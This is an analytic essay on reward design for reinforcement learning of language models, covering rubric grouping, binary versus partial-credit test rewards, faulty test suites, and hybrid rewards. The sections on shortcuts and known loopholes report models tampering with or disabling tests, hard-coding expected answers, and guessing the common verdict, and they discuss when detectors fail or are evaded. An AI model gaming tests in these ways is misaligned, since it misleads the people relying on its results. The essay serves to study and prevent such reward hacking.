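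The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on such checklists and scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that the training did not use, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

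The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was nearly 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. In another answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The study also tested the incentive without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The second and third columns of numbers come from two versions of the remedy described below.

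| Edit | Summed criteria | Grouped criteria | Grouped and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. When the reward was the sum of the criteria scores, deleting the most important advice barely lowered it, and mentioning one more item raised it by several times as much.

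### Judging related criteria together

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. A language model does the sorting once, before training. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

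If $p_i$ is the chance of meeting criterion $i$ and the criteria are independent, a group with total weight $W$ contributes $W\prod_i p_i$ to the average reward. The value of improving one criterion is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\Big(W \prod_j p_j\Big) = W\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

When a reward sums five equally weighted criteria, improving one of them always adds the same amount, say 1 unit. If the five are grouped so that the model gets credit only for meeting all of them, the same improvement adds about 0.04 units when the model meets each of the others 30% of the time and about 3.3 units when it meets each of them 90% of the time. The model therefore gains very little from meeting an easy criterion in isolation and much more from meeting the last missing one.

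The table gives average scores after training on the medical questions, over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, with critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
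| Grouped and rewritten (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Everything in one rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Neither shorter answers nor tripling the weight of the critical criteria solved the problem. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Adding up the criteria therefore explains only part of the loss. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so a model can still gain by adding material, and the answers of the model trained with it remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. An earlier paper attributed the same kind of failure to checklists that leave out important faults. Such omissions may well explain some of the remaining loss, since the original criteria did not forbid burying the main advice.

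Strict grouping does not seem essential. A version that gave each group a score from 0 to 3 reached 36.3 on appropriateness, about the same as ProRubric. The reward that puts everything into one group is the closest of these to the binary reward. It did equally well on appropriateness but had lower coverage, possibly because about two thirds of its rollout groups had zero variance.

These scores come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no doctor rated the trained models' answers. On an existing set of doctors' ratings, the judge agreed with individual doctors nearly as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). Two judge models that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on summed criteria, in 66% and 94% of the medical comparisons where they had a clear preference. These two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's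 answers were better than the untrained model's.

The effect also depends on the subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item without discussing it added much to the reward only in medicine. In science, where a criterion might require a full derivation, mentioning the right term was not enough. Science answers still got worse because the checklist rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for.

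### Collecting easy checks and cheating on them

At least one team rejected partial credit altogether out of concern about such behaviour. In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 programming problems. The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that, for problems with many tests, the team used only the 15 hardest, which also removed most of the easy ones.

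DeepCoder solved 60.6% of LiveCodeBench, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. The team's headline results include scores for that model and for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but not for a version trained on partial credit. The scores show that the binary reward worked, but the case against partial credit rests on the team's reasoning. For DeepSWE, a later model that repairs software, Together AI gave simplicity as its only reason for using a binary reward.

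The two tricks that DeepCoder's team wanted to prevent are different. A program that handles only the simple edge cases does pass those tests. The tests are valid and their results are correct, but the total is misleading. The same is true of the arithmetic program that ignores brackets and the medical answer that mentions every possible symptom. Different weights, grouped criteria or a binary reward can remove the incentive to collect easy checks.

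Tampering makes the test results false, for example when a model edits the test file. Changing the weights of the tests does not help, because a model that can fake one result can usually fake the others. Printing memorised answers falls between tampering and collecting easy checks, since the tests run as intended but no longer show that the program works. If two of 20 tests appear as examples in the problem statement, a program that prints their answers earns 0.10 under the pass rate and 0 under the binary reward. If the model can find or guess all 20 answers, it earns 1 under both.

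## Faulty tests and shortcuts under an all-or-nothing reward

Paying only for a full pass removes the incentive to collect easy checks, but it also gives every test a veto. If one test is wrong, a correct program may earn nothing. Suppose each of a task's $K$ tests is faulty with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole suite is sound is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^K$$

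If each test independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, a task with 30 tests has about a 74% chance of having no faulty tests, so roughly a quarter of such tasks have at least one.

| Tests per task | Sound suites, 1% of tests faulty | Sound suites, 0.1% of tests faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because an author who misreads a task may write several bad tests for it. If bad tests cluster like this, more suites have none at the same average rate of bad tests. Larger suites are still more likely to contain a bad test, and trainers often enlarge their suites to catch more wrong programs.

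### What a faulty test does to each reward

Suppose the expected output of test 9 in the bookings exercise contains a typo that no program will match. The binary reward is then 0 for every attempt, which wastes rollouts but does not mislead the model. The waste is greatest for methods that spend extra attempts on unsolved tasks, because a broken task looks the same as a very hard one.

Under the pass rate, every attempt loses the same tenth of a point, which cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean. The crashing, lazy, slow and correct programs now pass 0, 3, 8 and 9 tests. Their GRPO advantages are −1.36, −0.54, +0.82 and +1.09, exactly what they would be if the author had deleted test 9. (RLOO's advantages would be a tenth smaller than without the test.)

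The cancellation fails when some wrong programs pass the faulty test. Suppose the expected outputs came from a reference solution that mishandles nested bookings, so only programs with the same mistake pass test 9. In a group with three correct programs and one that makes the mistake, the binary rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the pass rates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. GRPO turns both sets into the same advantages, −0.58 for each correct program and +1.73 for the wrong one. RLOO's update is ten times smaller with pass rates but has the same direction. The pass rate helps only if the group also contains much worse programs, which lower the mean below the correct programs' 0.9.

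### How common faulty tests are

Two audits by OpenAI suggest how often this happens in software tasks. Both cover benchmarks used to evaluate models, so they do not measure the fault rate of any training set. Three experts had already examined each problem in SWE-bench Verified. That is an unusually careful review, and many training sets probably get less scrutiny.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. The audit covered only problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, which are more likely to be faulty, so that share does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would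 be faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task called for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its test file imported a helper function whose name was not in the task description. A solution without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test in the file runs, so partial credit helps little.

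In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. In one case, the original code change fixed three separate issues with a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. A binary reward for such a fix would be 0, while a fractional reward would still give it credit for the tests it passed.

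Tests like these can also reward a model for remembering the original project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. If this happened in training, the attempt that used the remembered name could be the only one in its group to earn a binary reward, even if the other programs were equally good.

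OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

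Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. An incomplete fix that passes these weak tests gets the full reward, whether the reward is binary or fractional.

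Weak tests may do more harm than faulty ones. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, tried to correct for both while training Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems. To strengthen the test suites, they collected programs that passed some of the existing tests but not all, then had a language model write inputs to break them. They kept a new test only if the reference solution handled it and at least one faulty program did not. The final suites had about 200 tests per problem, up from about 100.

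Zhang and colleagues expected some faulty tests to survive this filtering, so they also gave incomplete programs a reward of up to 0.1, based on the share of tests passed. The stronger suites alone raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.4% to 67.8%, and adding partial credit raised it to 68.4%. On Codeforces problems, the suites added 2.9 points and partial credit added 0.03. The gain from partial credit is small enough that it could be due to chance. It might be larger with worse tests, since this team had already worked hard to remove faulty ones.

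### Shortcuts on tasks the model cannot solve

A shortcut here means any form of reward hacking, such as tampering with the tests. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the model finds a working shortcut with probability $q$. The chance that the first rewarded attempt is a shortcut is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 0.01% and $q$ is 0.1%, this is 91%. Under the binary reward, GRPO gives the shortcut the same large advantage as any other lone success. The shortcut may also work on hundreds of other tasks, while an honest solution usually helps with only a few similar ones, so training can reinforce the shortcut much more often.

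Partial credit changes this because honest attempts also earn some reward for the tests they pass. For example, a group might contain three honest attempts that pass 30%, 60% and 90% of the tests, and one shortcut that appears to pass them all.

| Attempt | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | Pass rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −1.46 |
| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.37 |
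| Honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.73 |
| Shortcut | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.10 |

The best honest attempt now gets a positive advantage, and honest attempts also provide a signal in groups without a shortcut. If that signal leads to full passes soon enough, the model may learn the task before it finds the shortcut. But in groups that contain the shortcut, it still gets the highest reward.

Over many groups, the approach with the higher average reward wins, as with the two arithmetic programs in the previous section, so the outcome depends on how reliable the shortcut is. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, then under the binary reward a shortcut that gets no reward when it fails must work more than 30% of the time to win. If the honest failures pass half the tests, using the pass rate as the reward raises that threshold to 65%. Partial credit therefore protects against an unreliable shortcut,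 but one that works 95% of the time wins under both rewards.

Partial credit can also make a shortcut easier to learn. Faking a single test result earns some reward, so training could gradually lead the model to fake all of them.

### Experiments with a known loophole

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure cheating exactly. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives the problem and the test in separate files and returns both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the problem or disable the test. The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes, plus a small amount for the right format. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original puzzle.

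Eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained using GRPO with a group size of eight. When training started from the ordinary versions of the models, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the puzzle.

Before a second round, the models learned from 15,599 example solutions by o4-mini. The team had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, now cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always took the most probable token and on 85.0% with random sampling. Qwen3-8B also cheated most of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did. When the team removed the cheating examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result under any condition.

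Some of this evidence fits the idea that training favors shortcuts where honest success is rare. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. In two of the examples they print, trained models try to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, give up and cheat. The puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10, which the models did not find.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat, they solved fewer puzzles honestly. This can happen because a shortcut that nearly always works gets a higher average reward than an honest method that works most of the time.

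The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a judge model classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating before training and 38% afterwards. Most of the cheating solutions hard-coded the expected answers instead of disabling the test, so the model had learned more than one trick.

Khalifa and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment, from late 2025, in which a similar loophole in LeetCode problems let Qwen3-4B replace the function that ran the tests. The training set had 992 medium and hard problems, and the model solved about 20% of them before training. The reward was 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for the right format, and each run lasted 200 steps with 16 rollouts per problem.

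Before training, only 0.09% of the model's answers used the loophole or tried to. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such answer every four or five steps, far fewer than the honest successes. The model still discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. By the end, it cheated in 79% of its answers to the test problems, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never cheated. So a shortcut can take over even when honest success is much more common on average, perhaps because the shortcut also works on the 80% of problems that the model can't yet solve.

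### Where a penalty for cheating falls short

Both experiments tried reducing the reward when a detector caught the model cheating. In Countdown-Code, a detected cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model kept improving at the puzzle.

On a task with no honest successes, however, these penalties would have no effect. A group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 has the same GRPO advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The penalties probably worked because most groups contained an honest solution with a reward of 1, which lowered the cheat's advantage.

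The LeetCode experiment shows a related problem with detectors that make mistakes. The penalty removed the whole reward for correctness, so a detected cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, a cheat earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than an honest failure. One of the three runs with this detector learned to cheat.

Partial credit might have prevented this. If an honest failure passed 40% of the tests and earned that share of the 3 points, its reward would be 1.7, more than double the cheat's average. A larger penalty could also close the gap, but it would punish honest programs more severely when the detector wrongly flagged them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The paper provides a similar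 coding environment for Qwen3-4B, along with two in which the model can cheat without touching any tests.

Neither Countdown-Code nor the LeetCode experiment compared binary with fractional rewards. Apart from the penalties, each attempt earned either all of the reward for correctness or none of it. The test in Countdown-Code returns a single yes or no, so the pass rate would have equaled the binary reward. The claim that partial credit makes shortcuts less attractive therefore rests on the arithmetic above rather than on experimental results.

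### Guessing the common answer

When the task is a yes-or-no question, a model can earn a binary reward just by guessing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond the Verdict* while training ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges whether a program solves a competition problem. ARBITER can run its own experiments on the program but cannot see the official tests. Of the 20,000 programs in the training set, 85% were faulty.

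In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was right. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool use rose from 45% to over 70%.

The incentive is easy to calculate. If the model rejects a share $g$ of programs without looking at them, its average reward is

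$$0.85\,g + 0.15\,(1-g) = 0.15 + 0.7\,g$$

Without examining the programs, a model earns the most by rejecting all of them, which gives an average reward of 0.85. A model that examines each program earns more only if it is right more than 85% of the time. Deng and colleagues rightly say only that the results are consistent with guessing the common answer. In another run, with a different reward, accuracy also fell to 57.8%, but mainly, it seems, because long attempts ran out of time. The fall in tool use is therefore better evidence of guessing than the low accuracy alone.

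ARBITER's final reward gives a model most of the credit for rejecting a program only if the model finds an input that makes the program fail. A correct rejection by itself earns 0.05. Writing code that generates a test input earns another 0.05 if the code runs and 0.10 more if the input is legal. If the program being judged fails on that input, the model earns a further 0.75, and naming the right type of failure earns the last 0.05. Correctly accepting a program earns 1, because no single input can prove that a program is correct.

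With this reward, rejecting every program without evidence gets an average reward of about 0.04 instead of 0.85. Rejecting every program with a legal but useless input gets about 0.17, and accepting every program gets 0.15, so guessing no longer gets a high reward. After training, which also included a penalty for overlong answers, ARBITER's accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The share of faulty programs for which it found a working counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

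A trainer could also remove the incentive and keep the reward binary by using equal numbers of correct and faulty programs. Giving the same verdict every time would then earn an average reward of 0.5, and examining the program would raise that average whenever it made the verdict more accurate than chance.

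## Combining partial credit with a demand for full success

A trainer can use partial credit to get a model started and still demand full success. The simplest way is to train on the pass rate first and switch to the binary reward later. The trainer can also add the two rewards together, or let the verifier's verdict limit how far a finer score can move the reward.

### Switching rewards on a new puzzle language

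The best evidence for switching comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), whose *RL Grokking Recipe* introduces DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. To create tasks that no model had seen, they turned an old browser game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language. Robots enter a factory carrying a strip of coloured tape. A program can remove the colour at the front of the tape, add one at the end, and choose its next step based on the colour it removed. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

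The solution to every HAS puzzle is a program that tracks how much of the sequence it has just read and, when a colour doesn't fit, falls back to the longest part that still matches. In one printed example, the untrained Qwen3-4B instead writes a program that rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it misses any sequence that starts later. The program also leaves out the keywords that define each step.

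The untrained model had no full pass in 128 attempts per puzzle. Over the 100 test puzzles, that makes 12,800 failures, which puts the average success probability below about 0.02%. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 puzzles, so even at 0.02% only about one step in seven would include a success. Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 742 puzzles, using three schedules:

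| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Pass rate levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% full passes |
| Pass rate, then binary | Under 1% full passes for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The pass rate may have levelled off because simple programs pass many tests. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test whose tape lacks the sequence.

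Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for networks that start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. A long plateau followed by a fast rise is what one would expect when full passes are rare at first. The 450 steps before the rise contain 345,600 rollouts, so a success probability of only 0.01% would produce about 35 full passes, and a success on one puzzle can help with all the others. In the one-parameter policy from the section on rare success, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is tiny at first and grows with every success.

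The rise doesn't require partial credit either. The team trained the same model with the binary reward from the start on 6,000 tasks about simulating bouncing objects, some of which it could already solve. Full passes stayed rare until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. On HAS, partial credit seems to have mattered because it produced the first few successes.

Training on the pass rate before switching to the binary reward also helped when success was rare. In the REGEX family, where the tape must match a repeating pattern, the untrained model occasionally wrote a correct program. The model improved quickly and steadily when it trained on the pass rate for 100 steps before the switch, whereas with the binary reward throughout, it improved slowly and sometimes fell back. This comparison rests on training curves, so it provides little evidence of how much the final models differed.

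The warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the program must put colours at the front of the tape even though it can only add them at the end. The pass rate rose a little, then levelled off, and the model never produced a full pass. Switching to the binary reward at that point would have given it nothing to learn from.

### Replay and easier puzzles

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau on HAS by replaying successes. Whenever a puzzle came up again, they added up to three of the model's recent correct programs for it to the group. Performance began to rise earlier but rose more slowly, probably because an older version of the model had written those programs. They also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing. Performance again began to rise earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong program.

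Easier puzzles can replace the warm-up if they teach the right skill. The team first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. COMPR programs read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR are about equally hard for existing models, but the model reached near-complete mastery of HAS only after training on REGEX, and its success rate stayed low after COMPR. Matching a pattern, as in REGEX, is closer to finding a sequence, as in HAS, than comparing numbers is.

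### Why the same switch did little for ordinary code

Li and colleagues also switched from the pass rate to the binary reward, and their model ended up performing about as well as one trained on the binary reward throughout. Partial credit may not have been necessary, because the model trained only on the binary reward solved about 77% of the training problems at least once, which gave it plenty of successes to reinforce.

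That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the pass rate throughout solved few of the other 23%.

The problems may also have had too little in common. A correct HAS program shows the idea behind every other HAS puzzle, but a competition problem may need an algorithm that few others use. In that case, solving some problems would do little to help the model find its first correct solution to each of the others.

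Training time differed too. After the switch, the model on HAS went through its puzzles about 29 times before the sudden rise, while Li and colleagues' model went through its problems only about nine times before training ended. Sun and colleagues point out that a large mixed training set gives the model fewer chances at each hard problem.

A fourth possibility is that partial credit mainly taught the model the unfamiliar puzzle language, which would be no use to a model that already knows Python. The COMPR result counts against this, because the model in that result had already trained on four families in the same language and still did poorly on HAS.

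An experiment could separate the first two explanations with four training sets: a family of related problems the model never solves, a family it often solves, and two mixed sets, one of problems it never solves and one of problems it often solves. Each set would need one run with the binary reward and one with the switch, with the same number of attempts per problem. If only the lack of initial success matters, the switch should help on both sets of unsolved problems. If a shared idea also matters, the switch should help only on the unsolved family. Extending the runs on the mixed sets to 30 or more passes would show whether time was the obstacle.

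### Adding the rewards

A weighted sum avoids having to choose when to switch. With weight $w$ on the binary part, the reward is

$$R = w\,R_{\text{bin}} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{frac}}$$

In the bookings exercise, approach A always passes nine tests, while approach B passes all ten half the time and averages 0.7. Their expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_A] = 0.9\,(1-w) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_B] = 0.5\,w + 0.7\,(1-w)$$

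B is ahead when $0.7w > 0.2$, so $w$ must be above 2/7, or about 0.29. More generally, if A's average pass rate is higher by $D$ and B's success probability is higher by $S$, the condition is

$$w > \frac{D}{D+S}$$

The required weight rises as full passes become rarer. If B works only 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 0.46 and $w$ must be above 0.81. If it works 1% of the time, $w$ must be above 0.98. Setting $w$ to 0.99 meets both requirements and keeps partial credit as a weak signal for groups without a success, but it may not be safe.

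With GRPO, partial credit can have a strong effect even when its weight, $1-w$, is small. In a group with no full pass, every binary reward is 0, so each rollout's total reward is $(1-w)\,r_i$, where $r_i$ is its pass rate. Standardising the rewards removes the common factor $1-w$, so for any $w$ below 1 the advantages are the same as under the plain pass rate. The table shows two groups with $w = 0.99$, the first with no full pass and the second with one.

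| Pass rates in the group | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | −1.23, −0.31, 0, +1.54 | −0.005, −0.001, 0, +0.007 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.59, −0.58, −0.57, +1.73 | −0.34, −0.33, −0.33, +1.00 |

Partial credit hardly matters in the second group under either method. In the first group, GRPO gives the program that passes nine tests almost as large an advantage as the full pass gets in the second group, while RLOO gives it less than a hundredth as much.

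This can change which approach the update favours. Suppose B works 1% of the time, the policy picks A and B equally often, and $w$ is 0.99. B has the higher expected reward, 0.014 against 0.009, so RLOO's average update favours B. With GRPO and groups of 16, about 92% of groups contain no full pass. In those groups, A's advantage is about +1 and B's is about −1. In the other 8%, a lone success gets +3.87, but the failed B programs in the group get −0.26 each, which together cancel about half of that. On average, GRPO's update strongly favours A.

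The same arithmetic applies when a trainer raises $w$ gradually from 0 to 1. Partial credit fades out gradually under RLOO, but under GRPO, partial credit in groups without a full pass stays at full strength until $w$ reaches 1, then disappears abruptly.

With a large $w$, GRPO uses partial credit in groups with no success and mostly the binary reward in groups with at least one. This works well if the best failed attempts are steps toward a solution, but badly if they resemble A.

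A trainer who wants a weight to keep its meaning can avoid dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues do this in VeRPO. They calculate one advantage from the binary reward and another from the reweighted tests, then add them:

$$A = A_{\text{bin}} + \beta\,A_{\text{tests}}$$

Neither part is divided by its standard deviation, so halving $\beta$ also halves the effect of partial credit in groups without a full pass. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation before adding them would also preserve the effect of $\beta$, but a difference of one test would again count as much as a difference of many tests.

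Experiments that add a partial-credit reward to a full-success reward have had mixed results. VeRPO did better than either of its parts alone, but in the checklist experiment at Meta, the half-and-half reward's reported average was below that of the binary reward. The experiments differ in their tasks, their weights and how they score partial success, so they don't show which weight is best.

### Letting the verifier set the limits

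*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) takes the finer score from a learned reward model instead of a count of checks. Its method, HERO, is for mathematics problems, where the verifier usually has only a final answer to check and so can't give partial credit. The verifier sorts a group's answers into correct and incorrect, and the reward model ranks the answers within each set.

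Let $v$ be an answer's reward-model score, and let $v_{\text{low}}$ and $v_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest scores in its own set. The answer's position within the set runs from 0 to 1:

$$u = \frac{v - v_{\text{low}}}{v_{\text{high}} - v_{\text{low}}}$$

(A small constant in the denominator, left out here, makes $u$ zero when all the scores in a set are equal.)

The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

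(This $\beta$ is unrelated to VeRPO's.) With both constants at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer can't outscore an accepted one, however highly the reward model rates it.

Suppose three rejected answers have reward-model scores of 1, 2 and 5, and one accepted answer has a score of 4. Their rewards are −0.05, −0.025, 0.05 and 0.95, and their GRPO advantages are −0.68, −0.62, −0.44 and +1.73. If the verifier had rejected the fourth answer too, the answer with a score of 5 would have an advantage of +1.26 instead of −0.44. As with the weighted sum, the finer score alone determines the advantages in a group with no accepted answer, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

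Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised training, then trained it on three sets of 2,000 problems. One set had answers the verifier could check easily, one had answers in formats it often failed to recognise, and the third was an equal mix of the two. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two that needed GPT-4o as a judge.

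| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
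| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every comparison, and also on a second model, OctoThinker-8B. The reward model's scores on all four easily checked benchmarks are identical after training on the hard problems and after training on the mixed ones, which looks wrong. Someone may have copied a row.

Most of the gain seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. After training on easily checked problems, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 59.4% with no ranking, 60.3% with only the accepted answers ranked, 61.4% with only the rejected answers ranked, and 62.0% with both ranked. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks, the figures in the same order were 62.2%, 65.2%, 68.4% and 73.2%.

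Replacing the limits with a weighted sum removed nearly all the benefit. The best of three weights scored 58.7% on the easily checked tests and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the verifier alone. The scale of the scores may be partly responsible. If the sum used the reward model's raw scores, a ten-point difference weighted at 0.1 would outweigh the verifier's score weighted at 0.9.

Two other ablations are harder to explain. HERO multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this weighting added 1.2 points on the easily checked tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. But GRPO's standard formula cancels any common factor, so either they applied the weight after standardising, or the gain has another cause. They also found that the best $\alpha$ was 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1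 for mixed ones, and suggest that the wider reward range from a larger $\alpha$ adds variation in groups where every answer fails. Under the standard formula, a wider range would make no difference in those groups.

### How a learned score differs from a count of checks

A reward model scores the whole answer, so it can give a sound derivation with a slip at the end a higher score than a lucky guess. It could in principle score a sorting-based bookings program with a faulty merging step above the slow program that passes nine tests, because the first is closer to correct. A count of checks can't do that, but each point in it is for a test that the program passed.

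A learned score is also easier to exploit. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the easily checked benchmarks, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and later to almost zero. The 55.1% average in the table must therefore come from another run or an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy did not collapse when the training problems were easily checked. Making the reward model ten times larger didn't clearly improve HERO. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the easily checked tests but fell by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math.

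HERO's limits prevent the reward model from overruling the verifier, but they can't do this when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. The model being trained then learns from the reward model's score alone. Tao and colleagues measured how well the reward model tells correct answers from incorrect ones within a group. The median group scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though about 14% of groups were close to chance. This measure doesn't test whether the reward model ranks wrong answers by how close they are to correct, which is what matters in a group of failures.

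Some of the rejected answers may also be right. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based verifier in the paper's comparison accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the correct ones. When HERO ranks a rejected answer highly, it may be correcting the verifier's mistake instead of giving partial credit. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that grading failed answers helps on a programming task with sound tests.

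### What each design does without a full pass

The main difference between the designs is in the groups where nothing succeeds:

| Design | Group with no full pass | Group with successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, before the change | Pass rate at full strength | Pass rate |
| Switch, after the change | No signal | Binary reward |
| Weighted sum, GRPO | Pass rate at full strength | Mostly binary if $w$ is near 1 |
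| Weighted sum, RLOO | Pass rate, reduced by $1-w$ | Mostly binary if $w$ is near 1 |
| HERO, GRPO | Learned score at full strength | Mostly the verifier's verdict |

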